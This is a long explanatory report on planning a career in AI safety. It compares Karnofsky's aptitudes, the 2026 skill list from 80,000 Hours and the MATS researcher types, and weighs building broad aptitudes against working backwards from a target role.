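# Building broad aptitudes or aiming at a specific career path in AI safety

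## Two ways to plan a career in AI safety

AI safety is the work of keeping advanced artificial intelligence from doing catastrophic harm. People in the field worry about AI systems that pursue their own goals and escape human control, small groups that use AI to take extreme power, and AI that helps someone build a biological weapon. The career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours (2026) lists all three among the problems it now focuses on.

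The field is young and small. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a few dozen people worked full time on reducing risks from advanced AI in 2017, and over a thousand did by 2025. In May 2026, 80,000 Hours put the figure at "a few thousand", which probably reflects a broader definition of the field more than sudden growth. Either number is small enough to affect career plans, because a given kind of job may exist at only a handful of organisations, and in some years none of them will be hiring.

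Outsiders tend to think first of technical research. Researchers look for ways to make AI systems do what their developers intend and to detect when they don't, while engineers build the experiments and software needed for this work. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research*, these scientists and engineers work at the major AI companies, in universities and at independent nonprofits. Security specialists guard AI models and sensitive information against theft and tampering. Policy staff work in government departments, for politicians and in think tanks. Others explain the subject to the public as journalists, podcasters or film-makers, and some people start new organisations. The field also needs people to hire staff, run events and raise money. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety needs more than engineers* points out that hiring, events and fundraising don't require linear algebra.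 Avital, who wrote it, at first thought the field needed only technical talent and money, and went to graduate school for medieval history instead.

Many non-research jobs mix tasks, and the people who hold them are called generalists. 80,000 Hours describes several of these jobs in a review of management roles at growing safety organisations. A chief operating officer builds the systems for hiring, pay and management. A chief of staff takes on work for an executive, such as managing their inbox or running a whole hiring round. A programme manager designs and runs fellowships, workshops and events.

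### Aptitudes, paths and career capital

Career capital is the skills, knowledge, connections, credentials and savings that put a person in a better position to do useful work later. 80,000 Hours' *Our new series on building skills* (2024) adds character to the list and uses "runway" for savings, which can support someone through a badly paid job or a gap between jobs.

In this report, an aptitude is a cluster of skills that a person can build in many jobs and use in many others. It is learned, not inborn as the word usually suggests, although people differ in how well they learn it. Examples include managing projects and explaining ideas to people who do not yet accept them.

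A career path is a planned sequence of steps towards a particular role on a particular problem. Some paths have well-established steps. A would-be safety researcher can take classes in machine learning, read the field's papers and apply to a fellowship such as MATS, which trains safety researchers. Someone who hopes to work in policy can study economics or political science, volunteer on a campaign and apply to a policy fellowship. Fieldbuilding, which means recruiting and training people for AI safety and building the organisations that support them, has no standard pipeline, according to 80,000 Hours, so people who aim at it have to work out more of the steps alone.

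Both kinds of plan build career capital, and a year of work can serve either. People building broad aptitudes decide what to build next based on what they are becoming good at, while people aiming at a specific career path decide based on what their chosen role requires.

### Karnofsky and 80,000 Hours

The use of "aptitude" in this sense comes from Holden Karnofsky. According to his profile at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, he co-founded GiveWell, which recommends charities, and then Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), one of the largest funders of work on AI risk. He now works at Anthropic, the AI company whose president he is married to. According to Harvard's *Holden Karnofsky*, he helps design the company's policy for handling the risks of more capable models.

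Benjamin Todd and William MacAskill founded the charity 80,000 Hours in 2011, according to *80,000 Hours*, an entry on the EA Forum. The forum is the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good. The charity is named after the rough number of hours in a working life. It runs on donations and offers free advice through its online guides, podcast, job board and one-on-one service.

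*My current impressions on career choice for longtermists* (Karnofsky, 2021) compares Karnofsky's approach with that of 80,000 Hours. He thought the charity tended to emphasise paths to particular roles on particular causes. He emphasised aptitudes that people can build in a wide range of jobs, including jobs unconnected to the cause, and apply later wherever they turn out to be useful. He did not write as a rival to the charity, whose largest funder at the time was Open Philanthropy, and he said he had put much less time into the question than it had. He also thought people should consider several frameworks when choosing a career, because any single one can hold a useful insight and still be too dogmatic or too specific for a given person.

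Karnofsky wrote for longtermists, people who give great weight to the long-run future of humanity, and AI was only one of the causes they could work on. Someone might build an aptitude while working on AI and use it in pandemic prevention ten years later. People who have already settled on AI safety have less use for that flexibility. They can still choose their role, their employer and when to enter the field, so the case for building aptitudes has to rest on those choices.

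### One project manager, two plans

Later in 2021, in the 80,000 Hours interview *Holden Karnofsky on building aptitudes and kicking ass*, Karnofsky asked listeners to imagine two project managers. One hopes to learn the skills for a project management job at an effective altruist organisation. The other only wants to get good at project management and find out whether it suits them. Twenty years later, effective altruist organisations don't need project managers, but an AI company outside the movement has an unusual new job that requires similar skills and comes with a say in important decisions. Karnofsky thought the second manager had been asking the right question, while the first had a plan that did not work out.

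Suppose a woman has spent five years managing projects at a firm that makes hospital software, and wants to eventually do something useful about AI risk.

On the aptitude plan, she looks for harder projects wherever she can find them. She asks to work on the product release that involves three departments and an unhappy client. She moves to a small, fast-growing company because promotion there does not depend on a senior colleague retiring, and within a year she has a team. She judges her progress partly by raises and performance reviews, but more by the opinion of the colleagues she most respects. If they are lukewarm after two or three years, she tries a different aptitude. She chose this plan because of AI safety, although her weekly work rarely involves it.

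On the path plan, she first picks a role, research manager at an AI safety nonprofit. Research managers plan projects with the scientists, set goals, keep people motivated and review papers. They need some knowledge of the research, though less than the researchers have. Her choice is realistic, since 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* lists project managers among the people who can do this job very well without being great researchers. She works backwards from the role, learning enough machine learning to follow a paper and taking an introductory AI safety course from BlueDot Impact, which she later helps to teach. She also spends a day a week running a fellowship and asks working research managers what she lacks. After two years she has what the field calls context, a working knowledge of its problems, organisations and priorities, but she hasn't managed anything much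 bigger than before.

Karnofsky chose the ending of his story, and it suits the first plan. In another ending, just as easy to imagine, a safety organisation needs a research manager next spring and rejects the more accomplished manager at the application form because her answers show little grasp of what the organisation is trying to do. 80,000 Hours reports that experienced professionals do get early rejections of this kind and are often confused by them.

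### The ground between the plans

In the same interview, Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that the line between the approaches was "somewhat of a fuzzy distinction". Some of his aptitudes, such as academia, basically are paths. The two plans are better understood as ends of a scale, based on how much of the endpoint each specifies. He describes a path as having an endpoint, which can specify the kind of organisation, the problem and the kind of role. "Become an excellent manager" leaves the organisation and the problem open. "Manage people somewhere in AI safety" specifies the problem and the broad type of work. "Become a research manager at MATS" specifies all three, so a single hiring freeze can end the plan.

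Careers often combine the two approaches. 80,000 Hours' *Which jobs best advance your career?*, a chapter of its current career guide, describes Bilal Chughtai, who left a doctorate in cosmology after one week. He took a job that would improve his programming and studied machine learning on the side, which is close to building an aptitude. He then did a series of fellowships, a typical path into research, and reached Google DeepMind, where he works on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models. The same chapter describes a student called Elena, who knew that she wanted to work on policy for AI or pandemics but had no particular job in mind. She went to Washington for the summer and had coffee with every contact she had. One of those meetings led to an internship, and by 21 she was working at the White House. Both are success stories chosen by a careers charity, so they show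 that some people follow mixed plans but are weak evidence of how often such plans succeed.

The chapter also suggests that the 2021 contrast no longer describes 80,000 Hours well. It recommends established routes into policy, which is path advice, but it also recommends small, growing organisations as places to learn the general skill of getting things done. In advice much like Karnofsky's, it even recommends "anything where you might excel", because unusual success in almost any field brings a reputation and connections.

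### Terms from psychology and economics

Psychologists who study learning distinguish near transfer, which is improvement on tasks closely related to the one practised, from far transfer, which is improvement on tasks only loosely related to it. If the manager from the hospital software firm can use her years of drawing up timetables to schedule a research project well, that is near transfer, and if those years have also made her a better judge of which research ideas deserve money, that is far transfer.

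Labour economists treat skills as human capital, which makes workers more productive and grows with training. General human capital, such as knowing how to run a meeting or read a budget, raises productivity at many employers. Specific human capital loses some or all of its value when a worker leaves a firm, an occupation or an industry. For example, knowledge of a firm's in-house release system is specific to that firm, and knowledge of hospital purchasing is specific to that industry. Much of what people learn in AI safety is also specific. 80,000 Hours says one drawback of fieldbuilding is that it gives relatively weak career capital outside the field.

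Transfer is about what a person can do in a new task, while human capital is about what the person's skills are worth to an employer. The manager might be able to run research projects and still find nobody willing to pay her to do it.

Option value is the extra value of a choice that lets people decide later, when they know more. A job that could lead to five others has option value even for someone who will take only one of them. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Career capital* concludes that the less certain people are about their future career, the more they should build skills and connections that are useful in many jobs.

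### What the choice depends on

The aptitude plan works only if skills transfer between quite different kinds of work. If managing software projects well does little to prepare someone for managing researchers, then years of excellent performance elsewhere are less useful than they seem. The path plan depends on the chosen career still existing, and still being the right one, when the person is ready for it. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Karnofsky said that most people's best guess about where they will be in ten years is wrong, though he made an exception for well-defined careers that people have to join early.

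How fast skills lose their value also matters, and AI has made this harder to judge for both plans. Large, well-known firms used to give graduates their general training, but the firms' standard junior office jobs now seem to be among the easiest for AI to replace, according to 80,000 Hours.

The time available also matters. AI timelines are estimates of when AI will reach a given level, such as the ability to automate AI research. 80,000 Hours thinks systems that can do most economically valuable cognitive work are likely by 2040, a date it calls conservative, and could come much sooner. Karnofsky's story of two project managers covers twenty years, so someone who starts on either plan in 2026 would reach the end of the story in 2046.

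## Listing what you can do: the main catalogues of aptitudes

Both plans start from some idea of what a person can do, or could learn to do well. Three catalogues can help people work this out: the aptitudes in Karnofsky's 2021 post, the skills in 80,000 Hours' 2026 career guide, and the three types of researcher that MATS described in 2024 after interviewing people across the field. The catalogues overlap a good deal but sort different things, so someone who looks well prepared by one can look half-prepared by another.

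### Karnofsky's nine aptitudes

The broadest of Karnofsky's aptitudes is "organization building, running, and boosting". It covers work that almost every organisation needs, divided into twelve specialisations that include project management, people management, recruiting, fundraising, accounting and corporate law. People can learn each one at any employer that needs it. Karnofsky is keenest on small, growing organisations, where a newcomer can take whatever job is open and then try several others. He thinks people can often move between the specialisations, though less easily in communications, finance and law.

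Political and bureaucratic aptitude is the ability to rise to an influential position in a government, or in an institution like the World Bank. A well-placed official can change how much weight an institution gives its goals, whereas good operations staff help it reach the goals it already has. To build this aptitude, people first pick an institution, ideally one whose rules they could happily live with for many years, and then take almost any job there. Some later go to law or policy school. Karnofsky suggests that students consider a junior post first, because they can spend a long time in graduate school without learning much about the career itself.

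Karnofsky's entry on "conceptual and empirical research on core longtermist topics" is broader than its title suggests. It covers attempts to answer questions that affect what people should do, such as when AI will transform the world or how a funder should divide its money among applicants. He considered this one of the hardest aptitudes to succeed at, because researchers have to direct themselves. They can practise in a university, at an investment firm that tries to predict markets, or alone, by writing up one question in detail and publishing the result for others to criticise. He advises starting with any topic they have the energy for. Someone who does well on it has a good chance of a research career in a related area, even if the topic proves unproductive.

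Communicators explain well-developed ideas to a particular audience, which may be the general public or a few dozen officials. They start by choosing an audience they understand better than most effective altruists do. Then they take any work that brings regular feedback from that audience, even if it has nothing to do with AI. Journalism, public relations, blogging and podcasting all qualify.

Entrepreneurs found an organisation and build it up until it could carry on without them. Founders have to do many things just well enough, with little guidance, so Karnofsky recommends this only for people with a strong vision for a particular organisation. He suggests that everyone else take a job and watch for a gap they could fill. An ordinary tech start-up is good practice, although it can take more than ten years before the founder can responsibly leave. One reader thought this advice was probably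 right, but noted that charities from Charity Entrepreneurship, a programme that gives founders both ideas and training, seemed to have done better than the advice implies. A good incubator may make up for a founder's lack of vision.

Community builders bring together people with shared interests through introductions, meetups and recruiting. They can start in their spare time with people they already know.

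Software engineers can work on safety research at AI companies, or for any organisation that analyses a lot of data. One way to start is a coding bootcamp. Karnofsky thinks almost any programming job after that will build the aptitude, though one with talented colleagues is better.

The last two entries are information security and academia. People can build information security skills in security research or in a security job at any company, though Karnofsky guesses they would learn most at big technology firms. Academics choose a field early, earn a doctorate, publish and try for a permanent post. He advises them to focus on succeeding by their field's ordinary standards before worrying much about how directly useful their work is. He says information security, like academia, hardly differs from a career path. He also calls software engineering a relatively well-established career path.

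The list therefore mixes different kinds of category. Organisation building is a set of tasks, political aptitude belongs to a type of institution, and academia is an occupation with its own career ladder. Karnofsky explained his selection in a reply to a reader who had proposed negotiation as a tenth aptitude. The reader imagined an AI company in 2050 that has made a breakthrough and must deal with its investors, its rivals and the American and Chinese governments. People with the listed aptitudes could serve the company as researchers, engineers and good managers, but none of them would have settling conflicts of interest as their main skill. Karnofsky agreed that negotiation skills form a cluster. But he had mostly listed aptitudes that people can try early and build a career on fairly reliably, and he thought negotiation tended to come later, as people rise in organisations or politics.

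Another reader suggested teaching, perhaps as an extension of community building. The reader said teachers need to understand how people learn, know their subject, and run a course smoothly. Running a course is operations work, which Karnofsky had already put under organisation building. His categories often overlap like this, so a person using the list can expect to fit several entries.

### Hybrid aptitudes

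Some jobs require two aptitudes together. Karnofsky's example is someone reasonably strong at both software engineering and management, who can contribute more as a software engineering manager than as an engineer or a non-technical manager. He adds that researchers in effective altruism are often communicators as well. Even so, he advises against working on several aptitudes at once early in a career, because specialising is powerful. He suggests starting with one and adding another after noticing that the two would go well together. 80,000 Hours' *The most useful skills for making a difference* gives the same advice, with the same example.

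Job advertisements show how common such combinations are. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (2026) counts the skill tags that 80,000 Hours attached to AI safety and security jobs on its board between March 2023 and March 2026. Research and policy appeared together in 414 postings, and research and software engineering in 362. Nearly half of the policy postings and nearly half of the software engineering postings also carried the research tag. Of 349 leadership jobs, 73 combined management with operations, but that number is probably too high because the operations tag also covered strategy until mid-2024. The tags record only the most important skills for each job, and many senior jobs never reach the board.

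These figures are consistent with Karnofsky's advice, because the advertisements describe whom employers want to hire, while he was writing about the order in which people should develop aptitudes. But the figures do suggest that people need not wait for a chance to add a second aptitude. A policy analyst can see from the advertisements that research skills would probably complement their own, and start looking for ways to practise them.

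How much a second skill is worth also depends on the job. In *Which skills will be most valuable in the future?*, 80,000 Hours points out that salespeople should put most of their effort into selling, because employers judge them mainly on what they sell, while people who build organisations need some management, operations and marketing skills, as well as an understanding of what the organisation does. It also cites the economist David Deming, who found that jobs requiring both technical and social skills had grown the most.

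### The 2026 list from 80,000 Hours

When 80,000 Hours launched its own catalogue, a series on skills, in 2024, it said that Karnofsky's post and discussions with him had partly inspired the new focus. The series covered eight skill sets: policy and politics, organisation building, research, communicating ideas, software, experience with an emerging power, engineering, and expertise relevant to a top problem. The first five closely match entries on Karnofsky's list.

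The 2026 list instead sorts skills by how widely people can use them, and the choice of skills depends partly on how well they are likely to hold up as AI improves. The list appears in a chapter of the charity's career guide that Todd's *I'm publishing a book* describes as new to this edition.

Six of the skills are useful in practically any job:

- using AI to do real work
- looking after one's health
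- personal effectiveness
- making decisions and forecasts
- social skills
- learning how to learn

80,000 Hours recommends spending some months on the easiest improvements in each. Few people would build a career around one of these, and Karnofsky lists none of them.

Four more skills are nearly as transferable and can be a career's main focus: leadership and management, operations management, policy and political skills, and communications. Leadership and management includes entrepreneurship and deciding an organisation's strategy, while operations management is the daily work of recruitment, financial systems and offices. Karnofsky's organisation-building aptitude is thus split between these two skills, and his entrepreneur aptitude no longer has a separate entry.

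The rest are specialist skills. The charity's five main ones are machine learning research and engineering, AI governance and strategy, information security, expertise in an emerging power such as China, and expertise in AI hardware. It also lists a looser group that includes economics, robotics, synthetic biology and some branches of philosophy and history. It says that almost everyone should be able to agree on the transferable skills, but that people with other views about which problems matter could have quite different specialist lists.

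The 2026 list omits or narrows several of Karnofsky's aptitudes. General research no longer has its own entry and appears only within specialist fields such as AI governance. Academia is gone, and so is community building, apart from a mention of running in-person events under communications. But the list covers knowledge of particular subjects much better. For example, one of its five main specialisms fits a computer chip designer with ten years' experience, who has no obvious place among Karnofsky's aptitudes.

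### Connectors, iterators and amplifiers

*Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), a MATS study by yams (a forum username), Jones and colleagues, looks at aptitudes from the employers' side. In the winter and spring of 2024, MATS staff held 31 anonymous interviews, lasting from 30 minutes to two hours, with senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders, policy experts and others. The interviewers had set out to check a common claim that AI safety was mainly short of research leaders. The study gives their summary of what they heard rather than a count of answers.

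The study sorts people who work on technical safety research into three types. Connectors link theory with experiment. They choose experiments based on an original picture of the problem, and they often take a long time to produce anything useful because they first have to absorb and debate many other people's ideas. Iterators are fast, efficient experimenters. Early on, they may take up a question just because they have heard it is useful, and they develop better judgement by running many experiments. Amplifiers know enough to be useful as researchers, but they are best at managing people and projects or communicating. MATS describes its own research managers as amplifiers, so the project manager from the hospital software firm is trying to become one.

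Teams wanted different types of people. Safety teams at the big AI companies had long backlogs of experiments, so they ranked experienced iterators first and amplifiers second. Organisations with fewer than ten staff also wanted iterators, since most had formed around one connector's idea and had very little need for another connector. As organisations approached twenty staff, they began to need amplifiers more than any other type. Academics mostly asked for iterators but rated connectors more highly than the companies or small organisations did. For independent researchers, yams and colleagues relied on funders, who preferred proposals within established lines of research to many new ones. They inferred that funders would also favour iterators.

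Readers raised good objections to the study. One commenter, quoting the hiring plans of an interpretability team at Anthropic, said that managers were its most important hire and that the study undervalued research engineers. In reply, yams said that one manager makes room for five to ten more iterators, so a team can need a manager most urgently and still need more iterators in total, which a ranking of types can't show. Another reader compared asking existing organisations how many connectors they need to asking a company how many chief executives it wants. People with new ideas often start new organisations, and the study covers founders only briefly, by design. It also leaves out governance organisations, because the interviewers had too little information about them.

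The 2024 rankings are now out of date. In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman held 23 more interviews for *AI Safety Talent Needs in 2026*, published by MATS, this time including some people from governance. Technical teams still preferred iterators, but most of the technical organisations expected connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more of the routine experimental work. Demand for amplifiers was also growing. Ryan Kidd, who had managed and edited the 2024 study, told the podcast Into AI Safety that finding amplifiers was the low-hanging fruit of fieldbuilding.

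When a reader asked how the earlier study had held up, the reply was that the three types were still "pretty solid as archetypes", though some companies now wanted a mixture of connector and iterator. Governance jobs fit these types less well. Many resemble amplifier jobs, but they need people who know how government works, understand the technology and can explain it to officials.

### The three catalogues compared

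| Catalogue | What it sorts | How fine the categories are | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, 2021 | Clusters of skills, a few of which are really occupations | Nine broad entries; organisation building alone has twelve specialisations | Skills that usually develop late, such as negotiation; most subject knowledge; personal habits |
| 80,000 Hours, 2026 | Skills, habits and fields of knowledge | Fifteen main entries in three groups, plus a looser set of specialisms | Separate entries for general research, academia and community building |
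| yams and colleagues, 2024 | People, by their strengths in technical safety research | Three types, with few people fitting only one | Governance, founders, and support work such as law and finance |

The MATS types are the least useful to a beginner, because they describe people who already do research or work closely with those who do. They are more useful for predicting hiring, since an organisation's size is a fair guide to the type it will want next. Karnofsky's list and the charity's work better for someone with a career outside the field, because they cover most of the work that person is likely to have done.

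### Is research one aptitude?

A category helps with planning only if people who are good at one part of it tend to be good at the rest. 80,000 Hours' *Research skills* divides research into three forms. Academic researchers work on fairly fundamental questions that their discipline values. Big-picture researchers take on questions too messy to settle rigorously, such as how hard it will be to make advanced AI safe, and weigh many weak pieces of evidence. Applied researchers solve immediate practical problems, often in companies. The charity thinks the three forms share a core, but that someone who excels at academic research may be badly suited to the others. Its example is Neel, a mathematics student who hated writing papers, didn't think academia suited him, and became a research engineer at DeepMind. The MATS study names Neel Nanda as an iterator.

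Even within one form, research seems to require several abilities. William Shockley, who won a Nobel Prize for the invention of the transistor, collected figures on the publications and patents of research staff and found that a few people produced far more than the rest. He suggested that a researcher's output depends on several abilities multiplied together, including finding a good question, working out how to tackle it, recognising a worthwhile result and writing it up adequately. If there are eight such abilities, someone who is 50 per cent above average in each will produce about 26 times the average output (1.5⁸). If the same person is only half as good as average at writing, their output falls by two-thirds, to less than nine times the average.

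Shockley measured output and inferred the abilities behind it, but other things could produce the same lopsided pattern, such as early success that attracts money and collaborators. His account still fits what employers told MATS. Several growing organisations had looked for managers with good research judgement and found that the people with the strongest vision tended to be worse at compromise. Teichman's interviewees at the leading AI companies also treated testing new safety ideas and building them into products as separate jobs, and the second requires senior software engineers.

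It seems best to treat research as several related aptitudes. Someone who did badly in a doctorate has learned something about their aptitude for academic research, but less about their aptitude for running experiments in a small team. Likewise, an excellent academic record is weak evidence that someone could answer a funder's messy question in three weeks. The research tag on the 80,000 Hours job board doesn't distinguish between these aptitudes. It covers 43 per cent of the postings and applies to legal scholars as well as engineers.

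### Is communication one aptitude?

Communication can be divided at least as easily, by audience. In Karnofsky's definition, communicators start by choosing an audience and largely learn how to reach it. He also puts corporate communications and public relations under organisation building, although he recommends jobs in both as practice for communicators. *Emma's quick takes*, written by a communications professional, singles out translating between groups, which means putting the complex ideas of researchers or philosophers into a form that other people can follow. A press officer may be poor at this despite having excellent contacts.

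Aptitude for communication also depends on the medium. 80,000 Hours lists social media, newsletters, public relations and live events as different ways to use the skill. In governance, according to MATS, much of the work is explaining technical matters to non-experts in meetings, memos and briefs, and a document may be one page for one reader. The evidence is thinner than for research, because it comes from people describing their work and nobody has measured how often the same person is good at several kinds of communication. Someone who lists communication as an aptitude would still do well to note the audience and medium.

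### One person under all three

*Reflect on Your Career Aptitudes (Exercise)*, a worksheet that builds on Karnofsky's post, helps students and people early in their careers make a first list of their aptitudes in 45 to 60 minutes. They start with the problems they think are most important and the skills needed to solve them. They then imagine themselves in five years, and finally write down what they are good at now.

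Suppose a man who runs operations at a large hospital tries to list what he can do. He manages forty people, plans staffing and buys equipment. He also writes a weekly newsletter that explains to patients how hospitals work, and thirty thousand people read it. He has no technical training, and his knowledge of AI safety comes from a few podcasts.

On Karnofsky's list, his main aptitude is organisation building and his second is communication. He learned them in the recommended order. Karnofsky would want to know how good he is at each and whether some job could use both, such as running a small think tank that publishes for the general public. The newsletter has never mentioned AI, but it counts in full because he has learned to hold the attention of ordinary readers.

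He has three of the four transferable skills on the 80,000 Hours list: management, operations and communications. He has none of its five main specialist skills, a gap that Karnofsky's list doesn't show. His knowledge of hospitals might help him a lot in pandemic prevention, but it is less useful in AI safety. 80,000 Hours says that many of the highest-impact jobs require specialist expertise, so he might spend the next year learning about AI governance, where few people have more than a couple of years' experience.

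MATS's types give the least clear answer. He is clearly neither a connector nor an iterator, and he doesn't meet the study's definition of an amplifier, which requires enough technical ability to be useful as a researcher. But yams and colleagues report that organisations often hire amplifiers with little experience of AI safety, and they treat management experience as a strong sign of the type. An organisation of twenty people might therefore want him for work that, by the study's definition, he can't quite do. He could become a more convincing candidate by taking an introductory course on AI safety, which the study suggests for amplifiers who lack knowledge of the field.

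His newsletter hardly counts in this last list. Amplifiers can be managers, communicators or both, so he is in the same group as a hospital manager who has never published anything. That may not matter much for a job managing a research team's projects. But if he wants to explain AI risk to the public, the newsletter may be the best thing on his CV, and he would need one of the other two lists to see that.

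## Starting from your strengths or from a target role

Once the hospital operations manager has a list of his aptitudes, he has two options. He could develop the strength he might take furthest and look for a use for it in AI safety later. Or he could set the list aside, find out what AI safety most lacks, and train for a role that would help. Karnofsky made the fullest case for starting from strengths, in his 2021 post and in an 80,000 Hours interview later that year. Much of the case for starting from a role came from his readers and from his interviewer, Rob Wiblin, then head of research at 80,000 Hours.

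### Karnofsky's argument

Karnofsky first argues that starting from strengths helps people find out sooner what kind of work suits them. Whether someone gets a job on a particular problem depends a lot on chance, because there may be no vacancy when they apply. Someone who never gets the job learns little about whether the work would have suited them, and even someone who completes the first year of a 20-year plan learns little about year 15. But most people can find some job that involves managing projects or writing for an audience, and within a year or so their colleagues can tell them how they are doing. Karnofsky doesn't think starting from strengths makes the jobs people want any easier to get.

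The feedback is better for some aptitudes than for others. Karnofsky thinks communicators can get a good idea of their progress within two or three years. Independent researchers who are an excellent fit should need about a year of full-time work, or two to three years at one day a week. He found it harder to describe good progress in community building and called the later progress of a new organisation "a big judgment call".

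He then argues that how good people are at an aptitude usually matters more than which one they choose. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he said that employers want outstanding people far more than great ones, and great ones far more than good ones. Outstanding people also get to know each other, which leads to unplanned opportunities. For example, AI companies want impressive people on their boards, and many of those people became known for work outside AI.

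A wide spread in performance should affect someone's choice only if they can predict roughly where they will fall in it. Suppose work in aptitude A does twice as much good as equally skilled work in aptitude B. Someone who expects to be average at A and three times as good as average at B should choose B, by 3 to 2. If they expect to be only 1.3 times as good as average at B, they should choose A, by 2 to 1.3. Karnofsky thought predictable differences between causes or paths usually don't outweigh differences in how good people become, though he then softened this to say that the two are at least competitive. People need early feedback to predict how good they will become, so this part of his argument depends on the first part.

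He was also comparing only the aptitudes on his own list, which he had chosen because they seemed likely to help with longtermist goals, so he had already done some of the working backwards for anyone who uses it. Outside the list, he thinks the choice of field matters a great deal. If someone could either become the best basketball player in the NBA or barely finish a doctorate in AI, he would recommend basketball, but in almost any less extreme case he would recommend AI.

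Wiblin worried about people who will never be exceptional at anything but could be good at something important. If they focus on what they do best, they may end up with neither an important job nor the rewards of being exceptional. Karnofsky replied that the argument for playing to your strengths "scales down okay", because good people also have more impact than passable ones and meet other good people. He said he hadn't built a model of this. Wiblin's worry seems justified, because board seats and influential friends go mostly to people at the very top. For everyone else, the choice of role should matter more.

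Karnofsky gives enjoyment a good deal of weight, especially early on, because it usually takes years to become so good at something that employers compete for you, and people are more likely to keep going if they enjoy the work. One of his rules of thumb is to minimise N, the number of people who are more in demand for an aptitude than you are. Another is to take seriously your feelings about what to try next. He thinks people learn more effectively when they are curious, though he doesn't think these feelings usually point to the best place to end up. He has seen people force themselves into a job because they had calculated that it would do the most good, burn out, and then settle for work they could bear.

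Finally, Karnofsky considers people whose aptitude never leads to a job on the problem they care about. They can still donate, spread ideas among people who respect them, and stay ready to switch if an unexpected opening appears. The new job might mean a large pay cut, a move and a loss of status, which most people would find very hard to accept late in their careers. Being ready probably requires savings, some contact with the field and a willingness to give up a comfortable life. Karnofsky guesses that someone who is excellent at their work and truly ready to switch will often have more expected impact than someone who is struggling to keep a top-priority job.

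He gives no numbers, but whether his guess is right depends on how much more good the excellent person would do in the right job and how likely they are to get it. If they would do ten times as much good as the struggling employee does now, they do more good in expectation if the chance that the opening appears and they take it is above one in ten. If they would do only three times as much, the chance has to be above one in three. This ignores the good the struggling employee does during the years the other person spends waiting.

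### How much of this is evidence

Karnofsky acknowledged that he had little evidence. He told 80,000 Hours that it is hard to have "justified empirical beliefs about career choice". When Wiblin asked why progress on an aptitude should be easier to judge, Karnofsky said he wasn't really sure why he thought so. He had mostly looked at people whose work he admired and asked how they got there.

One of Karnofsky's examples was his wife, Daniela, who learned to manage people at technology companies before she moved into AI. Another was himself. His first job, at a company that made predictions about the economy, taught him skills he later used to start an organisation that answers messy research questions. These careers show that the route can work. But he chose them because they had turned out well, so they don't show how many excellent managers and analysts never found a way to use their skills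 on AI.

Wiblin, however, said that he and many people he knew had done very well in jobs they took early on because they expected to have a large impact, though they had also expected to be good at the work. Karnofsky agreed that looking for impact and looking for a good fit often lead to the same choice. When he started GiveWell, he was desperate to do it and also thought the world needed it. Careers like these are weak evidence for either starting point, because both could have led to them.

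The claim about differences in performance has the best outside support, such as Shockley's figures on researchers' output. But those figures don't show whether the spread among researchers is larger than the difference in usefulness between, say, information security and communication, and Karnofsky said that any ranking of his aptitudes by impact would be a wild guess. The claim that mastery takes years matches common experience. The claim about feedback is plausible for ordinary jobs with attentive managers. The comparison between the excellent outsider and the struggling insider is purely a judgement.

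### The case for working backwards

People who work backwards start with what has to happen for AI to go well, look for important work that too few people are doing, and then learn the skills it requires. This makes them less likely to spend ten years mastering a skill the field already has plenty of.

Wiblin made a practical argument for this approach. Experience of a problem and knowing the people who work on it help people get into the field, so they are partly aptitudes themselves, and someone who built their skills elsewhere would lack them. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that this was true of some jobs. A policy adviser on AI has to spend a good while learning about AI at some point, though they could advise on something else for their first few years. A manager may never need to become an expert. Karnofsky also knew excellent AI scientists who had started out in physics or biology and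 caught up "frighteningly quickly".

He thought joining a field too early could even be a mistake. If he had gone into AI at 23, he said, he would not have worked on deep learning, the technique behind today's leading systems, and would have learned methods that turned out to be much less useful. This is a real risk for people who choose a technical specialism many years in advance, but much less so for someone who wants a role that organisations are hiring for now.

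Some people can already get the job they want. Wiblin said that after reading 80,000 Hours' early advice on career capital, a few people who could have become AI safety researchers straight away planned to go into consulting first. He said the charity therefore began telling such people to take the research job. Karnofsky generally agreed. He thinks someone who shares his view of AI's importance and has two exciting offers should take the one in AI, even if it is less exciting.

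### The reader who carried on as before

About six months after reading Karnofsky's post, one reader commented that it had probably been bad for their plans. It had made them think they could carry on much as before, while paying slightly more attention to research, building organisations and perhaps communication. They now thought people should first identify the skills that would help the future go well, then learn them.

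The reader thought the post gave sensible advice to a community but might hold back an exceptional person. They wrote that they would recommend risky projects with a small chance of enormous success, such as start-ups, to an audience made up only of geniuses. They would not recommend such projects to a large group, because most of the start-ups would fail and leave the community with many people who had less to offer in a crisis.

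There are two problems with this argument. First, few people know early in their careers that they are exceptional, and Karnofsky was writing mainly for people who didn't yet know what they were good at. Second, a community can often bear more risk than one person can, because one big success may make up for many failures, as in start-up investing. Karnofsky also encourages people with a strong vision for an organisation to found it, so he is less cautious than the reader suggests.

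The worry about carrying on as before is harder to answer. The reader pointed out that people should be suspicious if career advice leads them to almost exactly what they were already planning. The author of a forum post read out on the podcast The Nonlinear Library saw this at an event for people new to effective altruism, where many used "personal fit" (how well a kind of work suits someone) to justify working on problems they already thought were important.

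Karnofsky might not see this as a failure. He ended his post by discouraging readers from making a radically different decision because of someone else's advice, and he told Wiblin that he often just gives people permission to do what they already wanted. Such permission helps people who are about to talk themselves out of a good plan, but it also reassures people with bad plans.

The comment is only one person's account of how their thinking changed, written without rereading the post. The commenter didn't yet know how their new approach would turn out, and suspected they were now investing too little in their skills. They recommended using both approaches, which is close to what Karnofsky had said about considering several frameworks.

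### Who is most useful in an emergency?

Another reader, Linch, questioned how much long preparation matters, starting with conventional success. Of the longtermists Linch knew, more than 60 per cent of those with doctorates from top universities regretted finishing them, and more than 80 per cent of those with medical degrees regretted theirs. Karnofsky replied that he hadn't meant people should collect credentials. He is generally sceptical of advanced degrees unless someone is confident they want a career that requires one. For people who build organisations, he had been thinking of raises, promotions and good relationships at work.

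They disagreed more about emergencies. Linch thought outstanding results in new areas often come from short periods of extremely intense work. Linch expected the most useful people at a critical moment for AI to be competent all-rounders who would drop everything to do work outside their specialism that nobody else was doing well. People who had spent 10 or 20 years preparing for one thing might find that the emergency needed something else.

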